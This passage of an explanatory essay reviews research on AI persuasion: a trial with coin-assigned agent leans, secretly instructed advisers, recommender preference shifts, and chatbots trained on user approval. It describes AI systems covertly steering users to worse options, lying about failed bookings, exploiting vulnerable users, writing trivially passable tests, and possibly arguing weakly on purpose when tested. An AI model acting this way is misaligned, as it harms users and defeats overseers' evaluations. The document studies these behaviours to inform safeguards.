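People describe such influence poorly even when no AI is involved. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers altered the asking prices on property listings. The false prices affected experienced estate agents' valuations as much as students'. The students admitted this, but most of the agents denied it and credited their professional judgement.

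Self-reports are no more dependable when one option is better. *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Sabour, Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to rate options in hypothetical financial and emotional decisions before and after talking to an AI adviser. Each decision had one option designed to be best. Two of the three advisers were secretly instructed to promote a worse one, and they raised the odds of people preferring it roughly five- to eightfold. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful. The neutral adviser scored 97.5% in the financial scenarios and 87.2% in the emotional ones, where one of the misaligned advisers came within a percentage point of it. A company that compared advisers might notice the financial difference, but one that surveyed users of a single misaligned adviser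 would probably be pleased with a satisfaction score of about 80%.

### How far the result carries

The sample was small and the setting artificial. The analysts understood causal inference but were new to farming, about a third had at most two years of professional analysis experience, and the cooperative was fictional. People may resist more when their own money or reputation is at stake. KIberblick reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Late registration leaves more room to choose an analysis that suits the data. Such choices seem unlikely to produce a 72-point gap, but they could matter for a borderline result such as the one on final recommendations.

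The trial also does not demonstrate superhuman persuasion. It had no comparison group in which human colleagues argued for a randomly assigned option, so the result might reflect how readily people accept any competent suggestion. In 77% of decisions, the agent said which option it favored before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, so many analysts may have had no opinion to change. Adding a group with human advisers would show whether the AI was unusually influential, but agreement was already at 86%, which leaves little room to measure a stronger persuader.

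*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes a study of 20 professionals who used an AI agent for a data-science hiring test while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions, and experts more often slowed down to inspect the agent's work. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that neither experience, education nor trust in AI reliably changed the effect in the Anthropic trial, though its fifty participants were too few to rule out a moderate difference. The two findings are compatible, because careful inspection helps people find mistakes, and there are none to find in a defensible choice.

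The trial measured how strongly an agent influenced analysts when the researchers had assigned its lean, but an ordinary user gets whatever lean the model already has. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned leans, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If analysts working alone would split evenly on a decision, an agent that always leaned the same way and argued as hard as the one in the trial would shift the split to 86 to 14. Readers might then take agreement among dozens of separate teams as strong evidence, when one model had produced it. IT之家 reports that the researchers warned about this kind of false consensus, including in reviews of AI safety. Evaluators therefore need to measure the strength of the influence with a randomised trial and its direction with repeated runs without an assigned lean. The repeated runs are inexpensive because they require no participants.

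A more capable model could undermine the test by arguing harder for the option it prefers. For example, a model that prefers option A might argue very well when the coin assigns it A, so that 86% of analysts choose A, and poorly when the coin assigns it B, so that 60% still choose A. The measured pull would be 26 points, although the same model might achieve 72 if it tried equally hard on both sides. Reviewers could grade the arguments without knowing the model's default preference. This should expose a large difference in effort, but a subtle one would be harder to find, particularly if the model could tell that it was in a trial.

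### Influence without a verdict

A pull of 72 points is a large effect, but it doesn't show whether the agent manipulated anyone. According to 新智元, Alex Imas of Google DeepMind called the result classic subliminal manipulation. That seems too strong, because the analysts could read every argument, check it against the data and ask for the other side.

However, the analysts could not tell that a coin flip had decided which view the agent presented as its own. When a competent colleague prefers one method, the preference is some evidence for that method, because the colleague may have considered points they didn't mention. The agent's preference provided no such evidence, even to analysts who trusted it as they would a colleague's. A follow-up trial could tell half the analysts that a coin had chosen the agent's side. If the agent influenced them much less than the others, most of its influence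 had come from trust in its judgement. If the difference was small, the influence had come mostly from the arguments themselves or the convenience of accepting them.

Tarsney's standard of informed endorsement gives no clear answer here, since a well-informed analyst might endorse either option. The agent would fail an intent target read literally, because its instructions made it an advocate. An audit of its training would miss the lean, which came from instructions added afterwards. The advisers in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues also got their lean from instructions, in a hidden prompt that offered 100 points for steering a user to the chosen inferior option and none for the best one. An incentive rule therefore has to cover both the instructions a business gives a model and the rewards used to train it.

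### Arguing both sides

Herdagdelen and colleagues propose that agents present the strongest case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. In the trial, the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. Turner suggests that users can write a file of standing instructions telling the agent to point out each judgement call and defend the alternative.

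The proposal addresses the main weakness the trial exposed. To test it, researchers would still assign the agent a lean by coin flip but require it to argue both sides. A pull close to zero would mean that the remedy worked. This test is needed because a presentation can look balanced and still favour one option, for instance by pairing a vivid argument with a dull one or by ending on the preferred choice. Comparing the two arms would reveal a slant that counting arguments would miss. More persuasive models will presumably be better at slanting a presentation that looks balanced, so a pass for one model shouldn't carry over to its successor.

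Requiring balance may also make a poor option seem more credible than it is, if the data strongly favour one method and the agent has to make the best case for both. The requirement suits decisions that qualified people would dispute, but someone has to identify those decisions. If the agent does this itself, it can influence the result by leaving a decision off the list.

### Rival advisers

A second remedy is to consult several AI advisers with different biases and let them correct one another. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can work under certain conditions, even if none of the advisers shares the user's goals.

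Their main condition concerns utility functions, which assign a value to each action in each possible state of the world. Some weighted combination of the advisers' utility functions must come close to the user's:

| Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*) | ≤ ε

for every action *a* and state *y*. Here *U*ᵢ is the utility of adviser *i*, *u* is the user's utility, the weights *w*ᵢ are not negative, *c* is any constant and ε is the permitted error.

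One of their examples is a doctor who consults medical AIs made by competing drug companies. Suppose the doctor must prescribe one of two drugs and cares only about the patient's health. Each company's AI also cares about health, but adds 0.2 to the value of any prescription for its own drug. The average of the two AIs' utilities is health plus 0.1 whichever drug the doctor picks, and subtracting that constant 0.1 leaves exactly the doctor's utility. But if the doctor can also recommend rest, the average adds 0.1 to either drug and nothing to rest. Competition therefore cancels the AIs' preferences for their own drugs but not their shared bias towards medication.

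Suppose the condition holds and a perfectly aligned adviser could have led the user to the best action. Then, by the main theorem, she does as well with the rival advisers as with the aligned one in every Nash equilibrium, meaning any situation in which no adviser can do better by changing only its own way of conversing. Intuitively, if the advisers leave the doctor with the worse drug, the weighted average of their utilities is lower than it could be. At least one adviser would therefore gain if the doctor learned the truth, so it has a reason to tell her. A second result covers a less calculating user, who honestly reports what she currently expects from each action and usually picks the best. A third covers a user who evaluates all the advisers and then relies on whichever one serves her best.

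The main theorem probably doesn't hold when some advisers are much more persuasive than others. It assumes that the user knows how each adviser converses and updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. Such a user responds only to the information in an adviser's messages, not to its eloquence. Real doctors can be swayed by eloquence. If one company's AI can talk nine doctors in ten out of a true statement by its rival, the rival gains little by making the statement, and the pressure towards honesty disappears. Assuming the less calculating user instead doesn't solve this problem, because her mistakes are random, whereas a skilled persuader's victims all err in the direction the persuader chose.

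Choosing a single adviser after a trial period is more robust, provided the user can judge the advisers by results. In medicine, for example, she can compare how many patients recovered, which doesn't depend on how charming each AI was. But Sabour and colleagues found that people rated advisers as helpful even after being steered to worse options, and a user who relies on her impression of each adviser could make the same mistake. When the question is how to weight the farms in a cooperative, there may be no later result that shows which adviser served her better.

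A separate difficulty is that competing advisers may be too similar. Collina and colleagues found that combinations of language models' answers to opinion polls matched people's answers better than any single model's did. This suggests that models differ in useful ways, but they may not differ on a given professional judgement. If competing advisers all have the lean that Claude showed in 91% of runs, consulting three of them will mostly make the analyst more confident.

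Researchers could measure how unequal the advisers can be before the remedy fails. They would give each analyst a strong agent with a randomly assigned lean and a second agent told to argue the opposite side, then repeat the trial with progressively weaker second agents. They would track how far the strong agent still moved analysts toward its lean, to find when the second agent no longer offset it effectively. Tarsney's hope that a weaker but honest adviser could compete with a stronger one depends on misleading people being harder than informing them. The weaker adviser doesn't have that advantage when both options are defensible, so this would be a demanding test.

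## Recommender systems: baselines for user change and objectives that ignore it

Randomly assigning which way an adviser leans can measure how strongly it influences one decision. A recommender system, which chooses the videos, songs or posts a person sees next, may influence the same person for years and gradually change what they like. Tastes also change without the system, so a rule about effects has to specify which changes count against it. Some researchers have tried to avoid that judgement by training recommenders as though they could not affect users' tastes.

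### Four baselines

Suppose a company is choosing between three policies for recommending shows to a new listener on its podcast app. Her interest in political shows starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Policy A gets 10 points of engagement and leaves her interest at 0.8. Policy B gets 9 and leaves it at 0.62, and policy C gets 8.5 and leaves it at 0.5. From each policy's engagement, the company subtracts 10 times the distance between her final interest and a baseline, then picks the policy with the highest score.

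| Baseline | Baseline interest | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 0.5 | 7 | 7.8 | **8.5** |
| Natural shift | 0.6 | 8 | **8.8** | 7.5 |
| What she wanted beforehand | 0.7 | **9** | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| What she endorses afterwards | Her final interest | **10** | 9 | 8.5 |

The natural shift baseline is 0.6, the interest she would have reached without the app, perhaps because an election was coming. B ends only 0.02 away from that, so it loses 0.2 points and wins. If the company uses her initial state instead, C wins because it left her interest unchanged. In the third row, she signed up hoping to follow politics more closely, and in the fourth, she is happy with whatever interest she ends up with. A wins in both rows, although she had asked for a change in the third and the change produced her approval in the fourth.

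Small errors in the baseline can also change the winner. B wins only if the company's estimate of her natural interest lies between 0.535 and 0.66, so A would win if the estimate were 0.67.

If the baseline is the user's initial state, all personal growth counts as damage. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the time a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. A chatbot that keeps serving those preferences will encourage the same patterns, even if he would have come to question them.

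The natural shift baseline allows for change, but it penalises welcome influence as well as unwelcome influence. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that some users like the way a recommender changes their tastes. They would judge the change by the user's meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. They give the example that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recipe app that brought this about would benefit the user, even though the change would not have happened naturally.

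Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item will change someone's tastes and ask for consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. This respects the user more than a penalty chosen by the company does. However, they acknowledge that a recommender might first change the user's meta-preferences (preferences about their own preferences) and then obtain consent legitimately. They consider meta-preferences more stable than ordinary tastes, but nobody knows how much harder they are to change. The wording of the form that records them also matters, since *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that rewording the question alone can meaningfully shift the preferences people express.

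Unlike all of these baselines, a user's later endorsement can count in favor of a change they could not have asked for, such as a love of jazz in someone who had never heard any. But it is also the baseline that a persuasive system can most easily corrupt.

### What strong persuasion and universal use do to the baselines

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues describes how this could happen without lying. Alice has health problems, so she asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries produces more satisfaction than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant ends up supporting her unhealthy diet. Alice is truly satisfied with the result, but it would have horrified her when she made the request.

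Testing whether Alice is sincere would not help, because she is. Waiting a week before asking her works only if the assistant's influence fades by then, but she talks to it every day. A change from her earlier judgement would not by itself show manipulation, because people also change their minds when they learn something.

Persuasive ability makes this worse. A weak persuader usually gets more approval by giving people what they already want, but a strong enough persuader can get the same approval with less effort by changing what they want.

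A different weakness of natural shifts is that someone has to estimate them from people the system has not influenced. Suppose nearly everyone uses similar podcast apps, and these have already moved people like the listener to an interest of 0.75. If the company mistakes that for the natural shift, policy A scores 9.5, B scores 7.7 and C scores 6. The most aggressive policy now looks close to natural because competing apps have already shifted people's interests in the same way.

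Taking the technology away from some people at random only partly solves this. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment that removed people's access to Facebook before the 2018 US election. The participants consumed less news, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. But their friends, newspapers and politicians were still on Facebook, so the experiment could not show what their views would have been if Facebook had never existed. Records from before AI became common avoid this problem, but they can't show how people would have reacted to later events without AI.

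It would be more useful to delay a new system's release in randomly chosen towns or schools. Comparing whole communities would capture some of the influence that passes between friends, which a comparison of individuals misses. Researchers would have to arrange the delay before the system was in use everywhere, and they would learn only its effect beyond that of the AI people already used.

### Estimating and penalising shifts in taste

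A company also needs to predict how a policy will change users' tastes before it uses that policy on anyone. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for doing this with the records that recommenders already keep.

1. Collect logs of the items that past recommenders showed each user and the items the user chose.
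2. Train a model to infer a user's current tastes from this history and predict the next choice. This requires an assumption about how tastes lead to choices.
3. Show the model a list of items from a new recommender, sample the choice it predicts, add that choice to the history and repeat. The result is a forecast of how tastes would develop under a recommender that nobody has deployed.
4. Repeat the simulation with a recommender that picks items at random. The researchers treat the resulting change in tastes as an approximation of the natural shift.
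5. Train the new recommender for engagement, but also reward it for items that users would have valued with their initial tastes and with their naturally shifted tastes.

The measure of distance isn't the plain gap from the podcast example. It compares how much users value the items they chose under two sets of tastes:

D = Σ E[ *x*ₜ · *u*ₜ − *x*ₜ · *s*ₜ ]

Here *x*ₜ describes the item chosen at time *t*, *u*ₜ is the user's tastes under the recommender, and *s*ₜ is the baseline tastes. The dot product of an item and a set of tastes gives the item's value to someone with those tastes, and E is the average over possible outcomes. D is large if the listener comes to love angry political shows that she would have disliked had her tastes shifted naturally.

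This measure covers only the items that users choose, so it can miss changes in their taste for other items. Suppose the app stops recommending comedy and the listener loses her taste for it, while her interest in politics develops naturally. Her political shows are worth the same under both sets of tastes, so D is zero even though the app has narrowed what she enjoys. An evaluator could fix this by scoring a fixed sample of the whole catalogue under both sets of tastes.

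Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, who gradually adopted tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy. The recommenders were trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system towards actions that earn more reward. A recommender trained only for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, but the same items scored −1.09 when judged by users' naturally shifted tastes. Adding the penalty lowered engagement to 5.28 and raised the score under natural tastes to 4.57. The paper calls the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30%, which a company would be unlikely to accept voluntarily.

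Those recommenders were trained on the true simulated users. In practice a company would have only a learned model of its users, so the researchers also trained and evaluated recommenders with a learned model. That model still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but it overestimated the unpenalised recommender's combined score as 7.17, when the true score was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised recommender was 15.15, close to the true 15.52.

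This error is worrying because it favours the recommender that manipulates. A system trained against a model of users will tend to find behaviour that the model wrongly rates highly, and a more capable system will presumably find more of it. The ranking was still correct here because the true difference was so large. When the difference is smaller, as between policies A and B, an error of this kind could easily reverse the ranking.

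The random recommender is also a questionable substitute for life without the app, where the listener would have heard about shows from friends and newspapers, which don't recommend at random. The researchers chose it because it at least removes the recommender's own selection. They also say that their list of safe shifts is incomplete. The experiment shows that a penalty can hold a recommender close to a chosen baseline, but not whether real users would consider that baseline a good one.

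### Causal influence diagrams

An incentive target concerns whether changing the listener's tastes helps the recommender earn reward. *Agent Incentives* makes this precise with causal influence diagrams. Each diagram has a node for the system's decision, a node for its reward and nodes for everything that links them, with arrows showing which nodes affect which.

In the podcast app, one arrow runs from the recommendations to listening time, which is the reward, because people listen to shows that suit them. Another route runs from the recommendations to the listener's interest in politics, and from there to listening time. The system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can use that variable as a means of changing its reward. Formally, for every policy that earns the most reward, and for some alternative decision *d*,

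E[*U*] ≠ E[*U* with *X* set to *X*(*d*)]

where *U* is the reward, *X* is the variable and *X*(*d*) is the value *X* would have had under decision *d*. Everything else follows from the decision actually made. If swapping only the listener's political interest in this way changes expected listening time, her interest is a useful lever.

The paper proves that an evaluator can check from the diagram alone whether such an incentive is possible. It is possible only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. The listener's later interest is on such a chain, but her original interest is not, because today's recommendations can't change the past.

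The proposed fix is to reward the app for predicted listening time instead of actual listening time. A separate model of the listener's original tastes makes the prediction, so changing her tastes no longer increases the reward, but finding shows she would like still does. The prediction has to exclude the effects of earlier recommendations, or the data will restore the incentive to change her tastes. The paper suggests training the model to predict how many clicks each item would get if the app offered it on its own.

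This analysis can be done without measuring how persuasive the system is, which is an advantage over penalising effects. But a diagram shows only whether an incentive can exist, not how strong it is. A regulator with only the diagram could not distinguish a recommender that gains a few seconds of listening by changing tastes from one that depends on changing them.

### Training a system to ignore its effect on the user

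Farquhar and colleagues extended this repair to systems that make many decisions in sequence. They call a part of the environment, such as political beliefs, a delicate state if it is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate influence. A path-specific objective trains the system only on those effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate state.

1. The designers divide the environment into delicate and ordinary parts. In the podcast app, the listener's political interest is delicate, while her loyalty to the app might be ordinary.
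2. They draw the causal diagram and cut every path from the system's action to the delicate state.
3. They choose a baseline for how the delicate state develops. They can simulate it under a trusted default policy, apply a rule about how it normally changes, or hold it fixed.
4. They calculate the reward each action would earn if the delicate state followed the baseline while everything else responded to the action.
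5. They train the system to maximise this calculated reward.

Suppose the app can recommend either a provocative political show or a comedy today, and will recommend a political show tomorrow whichever it picks. The listener would play the provocative show for 0.5 hours, and it would raise her political interest from 0.5 to 0.8. She would play the comedy for 0.6 hours, and her interest would stay at 0.5. Tomorrow she will listen for as many hours as her interest score. Ordinary training teaches the app to recommend the provocative show, because that leads to 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 hours of listening over the two days, while the comedy leads to 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1.

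A path-specific objective gives the app no credit for making her more political. It holds her interest at 0.5, so the provocative show gets only 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 and the comedy scores higher.

Now suppose the provocative show is also more entertaining and earns 0.7 hours today. Its path-specific score is 1.2, which beats the comedy's 1.1. The app recommends it because it is more entertaining, but the listener's interest still jumps to 0.8, so the objective removes the incentive to change her without preventing the change.

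Farquhar and colleagues found the same thing in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. All three kinds of baseline slowed the drift in preferences but didn't stop it. They caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed users the same topics repeatedly.

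The researchers call a delicate state stable if such accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling or even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, because people already encounter influences in many directions. But they also describe a user whom a recommender could radicalise just by showing interesting content, because the content that user finds most interesting happens to be radicalising.

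Superhuman persuasion makes it harder to assume that users' beliefs will stay stable. People's political beliefs have withstood ordinary advertising and arguments, but a system that explains everything more convincingly than any human does could move them much further by accident. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that AI answers can strengthen or weaken people's convictions even when nobody intends it, sometimes without changing which side they take. Removing the incentive to change beliefs still helps, because the system then won't search for the most effective way to do it, but the accidental changes may grow as systems become more persuasive.

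### Why the incentive remedy still needs a baseline

The choice of baseline affects what a path-specific system does. Suppose the podcast app is choosing a series to queue for next month. The listener would play 0.55 hours per episode of a comedy series, while for a political series the hours per episode would equal her interest score. If the designers hold her interest at 0.5, the app queues comedy. If they expect a natural shift to 0.6, it queues politics.

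Mistakes in this baseline do less damage than mistakes in a penalty's baseline. A wrong estimate may lead the app to recommend the wrong series, but as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the app's own actions, it doesn't reward the app for changing the listener. The incentive target is therefore more robust than the effect target when nobody can observe natural behaviour.

However, the proviso becomes harder to meet as AI use spreads. If the company re-estimates the natural shift every year from people its recommender has already influenced, the recommender's past choices affect the baseline. Training over a long enough period could then reward influence again. An outside body could reduce this risk by fixing the baseline before training and excluding the company's later data.

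Side effects can also become part of the baseline. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path beside a river. An agent trained with their method doesn't push the person in, but it takes the short path if the person falls in for some other reason. This seems sensible here, but a recommender that accidentally made a listener more political in January would similarly take her new interest as its starting point in February, and these accidental changes could add up.

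A mistake in the causal diagram is more serious than an inaccurate baseline. If the designers protect the listener's political interest but leave out her anger, and angry people listen longer, training still rewards the app for making her angry. Designers can cause the same problem by wrongly classifying a variable as one the system may influence. In the simulation, the researchers allowed the recommender to increase users' loyalty, on the view that a service may build loyalty by being good. For a companion chatbot, though, loyalty might mean that a lonely person feels unable to stop using it.

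Experiments can't fully resolve these uncertainties. To measure a path-specific effect over several steps, researchers would need to observe a listener who responds to the recommendations in every way except through her political interest. No such listener exists, and researchers can simulate one only by assuming much of the causal structure they wanted to check.

An auditor could at least test the finished system for leftover incentives by running it in two simulated environments that differ only in how much future listening a change in political interest produces. A properly trained system should recommend the same shows in both as long as the listener's current interest is the same. If it recommends more provocative shows in the environment where becoming more political leads to more listening, the remedy has failed.

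### Influenceable preferences

Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined whether a better objective could solve the problem in principle. They modeled the user's preferences as part of the environment, so an AI's actions can change the standard by which the user judges those actions. They compared eight objectives, assuming that designers know exactly how preferences change. Each either encourages undesirable influence in some situations or is so cautious that the AI often does nothing.

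In one example, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially rates his first exposure to conspiracy content at −100, but once he believes it, he rates each further exposure at +100. A recommender that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment accepts the initial loss, because the gains exceed it from the third step onwards. An objective that judges everything by his final preferences is even more permissive, because it ignores his initial objection. The researchers liken the standard way of training language models on human feedback to this final-preference objective, because people judge a response after reading it.

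Using natural preferences as the standard does not reliably prevent influence either. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. Left alone, he would keep this ambition but never act on it. An assistant that serves this natural preference pushes him into poetry, which he then hates. The assistant changed his preferences and made him miserable, even though the baseline was accurate and the assistant followed it.

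Limiting how far ahead the AI plans has mixed results. A system that optimizes only for the next step can't learn a manipulation that takes ten steps, but it can learn clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

The paper's most cautious proposal allows an AI policy only if every version of the user that the AI could produce would rate that policy at least as good as having no AI. Among the allowed policies, it selects one that no alternative improves on for every version. This rules out turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but because his two possible selves disagree, it also rules out everything else except doing nothing.

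Greater persuasive ability would make that rule stricter, because a superhuman persuader might produce hundreds of versions of Bob, each with a veto, while a weak recommender can produce only a few. The rule would make such a persuader safe mainly by stopping it from acting. It might still suit narrow tasks in which every version of a person wants the same thing, such as booking the cheapest train.

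Carroll and colleagues show that retelling Bob's example with a different story, while keeping every number the same, can make the influence seem desirable. A formula that uses only the numbers must treat both stories alike, so someone has to make a moral judgement about which influences are legitimate. Neither better data nor a more capable AI removes the need for that judgement.

Kanwal and Tran respond by combining several constraints. Among other things, users must endorse the outcome at the end, the AI must not increase their factual errors, and there are limits on how far and how fast their preferences may move from a baseline. The limits on movement and error address the main weakness of endorsement, since an AI that can't move Alice very far has less power to produce her approval. But Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline open, suggesting minimal intervention in some settings and a human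 tutor in education, and they have not tested the framework on people.

Their limit on influence also misses some changes because it compares only the average preferences that two policies would produce. Suppose a policy is equally likely to push the podcast listener's political interest to 0 or to 1, while the baseline leaves it at 0.5. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so the measured influence is zero. Comparing the distributions of outcomes instead of their averages would detect this influence.

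### Applications to language models

Researchers have applied parts of this work to language models, but mostly for other purposes. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to applying it to training. It uses causal influence diagrams to design a training method for agents based on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The method rewards each step immediately and adds an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The agent gets no reward for what actually happens later, so it has no incentive to set up future rewards that the overseer would not approve of.

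In one experiment, an agent wrote software tests and then wrote code to pass them. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote tests that were trivially easy to pass. An agent trained with the new method scored lower on its training reward but wrote better code, as measured by independent tests. This shows that incentive analysis can improve a language model's behaviour in a small, controlled task.

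The method doesn't protect users from a persuasive chatbot, though. The researchers say it can't prevent sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear, because a single flattering reply can earn approval immediately. The agent also still has an incentive to influence the overseer who judges its steps. If the overseer is the user, that is the influence an anti-manipulation rule should prevent.

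In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language model instead draws one of these diagrams for its task and consults it before acting. Outsiders can then inspect the diagram, but the method does not change the model's training incentives. *RAIE* (2026) describes a language-model-based recommender that updates itself as users' tastes change. It treats those changes as a reason that old predictions become outdated and does not address whether the recommender caused them.

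Penalising a chatbot for shifting beliefs would require a model that predicts those shifts. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) had language models predict how far people's beliefs moved in manipulative conversations, and the predictions correlated with the actual shifts at 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o did best, with a typical error of about 20 points. Guessing the average shift for everyone would have given an error of about 22, so the predictions are too weak to judge what a chatbot did to one person. They might be good enough to compare policies across thousands of people, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out, which left GPT-4o with an average error of only 1.3 points.

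None of these projects trains a chatbot with a natural-shift penalty or a path-specific objective for its users' beliefs. Training a chatbot this way would be harder than training a recommender. A chatbot writes new text instead of choosing from a catalogue, and a conversation can affect a person's beliefs, mood and trust at once, so designers would struggle to draw the diagram. The default action is also unclear. A recommender can default to showing random items, but a chatbot that replies at random is useless, and refusing to answer a question about vaccines may influence the person who asked.

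A practical default might be a short, sourced answer from a fixed older model. Developers could train one chatbot to maximise users' actual approval and another to maximise the approval predicted for users who had read only the default answer. They would then randomly assign people to one of the chatbots or the default and measure their beliefs over several months. If both chatbots moved people's beliefs equally far from those of the default group, most of the influence would be a side effect, and removing the incentive to change users would have achieved little.

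## Chatbots trained on user approval: what incentive analysis must know about training

Many chatbots have a thumbs-up button, which gives developers an easy way to measure user approval. Under an incentive target, training on that measure is a warning sign, because a chatbot can earn a thumbs-up by influencing the user. Experiments and one public failure support this concern. But the same reward can produce a manipulative chatbot or a fairly harmless one, depending on details of training that outsiders rarely see.

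### Simulated users with a weakness

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with ordinary safety training, on the approval of simulated users. Language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies.

| Setting | Turns | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
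|---|---|---|---|
| A user in therapy feels tempted by, say, drugs | 1 | Support for the temptation | To encourage it |
| A booking tool fails out of the user's sight | 2 | Apparent success | To lie that it had booked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | 2 | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question | 1 | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

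In each round, the chatbot held a batch of conversations and the researchers picked out those with especially high or low ratings. They then used a training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to make replies like those in the high-rated conversations more likely and replies like those in the low-rated ones less likely. The updated chatbot produced the conversations for the next round. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on.

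The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward sound advice. A minority gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged their harmful plans, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage their plans while advising everyone else properly. This happened even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

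Targeting of this kind is hard to find by sampling. Suppose a chatbot encourages self-destructive plans in 80% of its conversations with vulnerable users and never with anyone else. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the overall rate is 1.6%, so an auditor who reads 100 random transcripts should expect to find one or two cases. The auditor could test for targeting more efficiently by sending the chatbot the same message twice and changing only the description of the user.

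Standard tests also missed the problem. The trained chatbots often scored no worse than the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference disappeared.

### Why the safeguards failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They did improve the chatbot's benchmark scores, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the safeguard was working.

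The second safeguard used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking at all, which the filter was worse at recognising. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that passed. An auditor who inspected only the filtered data might have approved it.

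Neither safeguard changed the reward, so the chatbot still gained from any influence the filter did not catch. This supports targeting the incentive itself. But the experiment can't show how common such users are, because the researchers wrote the instructions that determined what the simulated users liked. They also concede that the setting about trying something harmful was unrealistic.

### What later experiments found

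The closest thing to a replication is *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* by Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026). They adapted three of the four settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they measured how much more harmful its replies to vulnerable users were than its replies to others.

Harmful targeting emerged again, but its relation to model size depended on the setting. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in the therapy setting (rank correlation −0.84, on a scale from −1 to 1) and more in the advice and political settings (0.81 and 0.72). To find out why, the researchers gradually made the advice setting more like the therapy one. Calling the chatbot a therapist was enough to eliminate the correlation between size and harm. The results came close to the therapy pattern only when they also described the vulnerable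 users explicitly and removed clues from the users' writing style.

One proposed explanation is that larger models respond better to explicit signs that caution is needed, but are also better at detecting and exploiting subtle signs, such as a tone that seeks validation. This is a problem for real products because few customers say outright that they are easily influenced.

Safety training made a large difference. In the therapy setting, two models without it became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size as those two showed little or no exploitation. The larger chat models often earned high ratings in safer ways, such as asking the simulated users questions. But the models' behaviour before training on user approval did not predict which would become harmful. One showed no increase in harmful targeting for the first half of that training, then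 overtook two smaller models.

The training method may also matter. Williams and colleagues chose the ten best and ten worst conversations from each batch of 160, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if it scored well. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, which mostly reinforces behavior a model already shows fairly often. An auditor who knew only that both teams rewarded user approval would miss this difference.

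Meta tested an approval reward on users of its chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would receive a heart emoji, then added that prediction to the rewards for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
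|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

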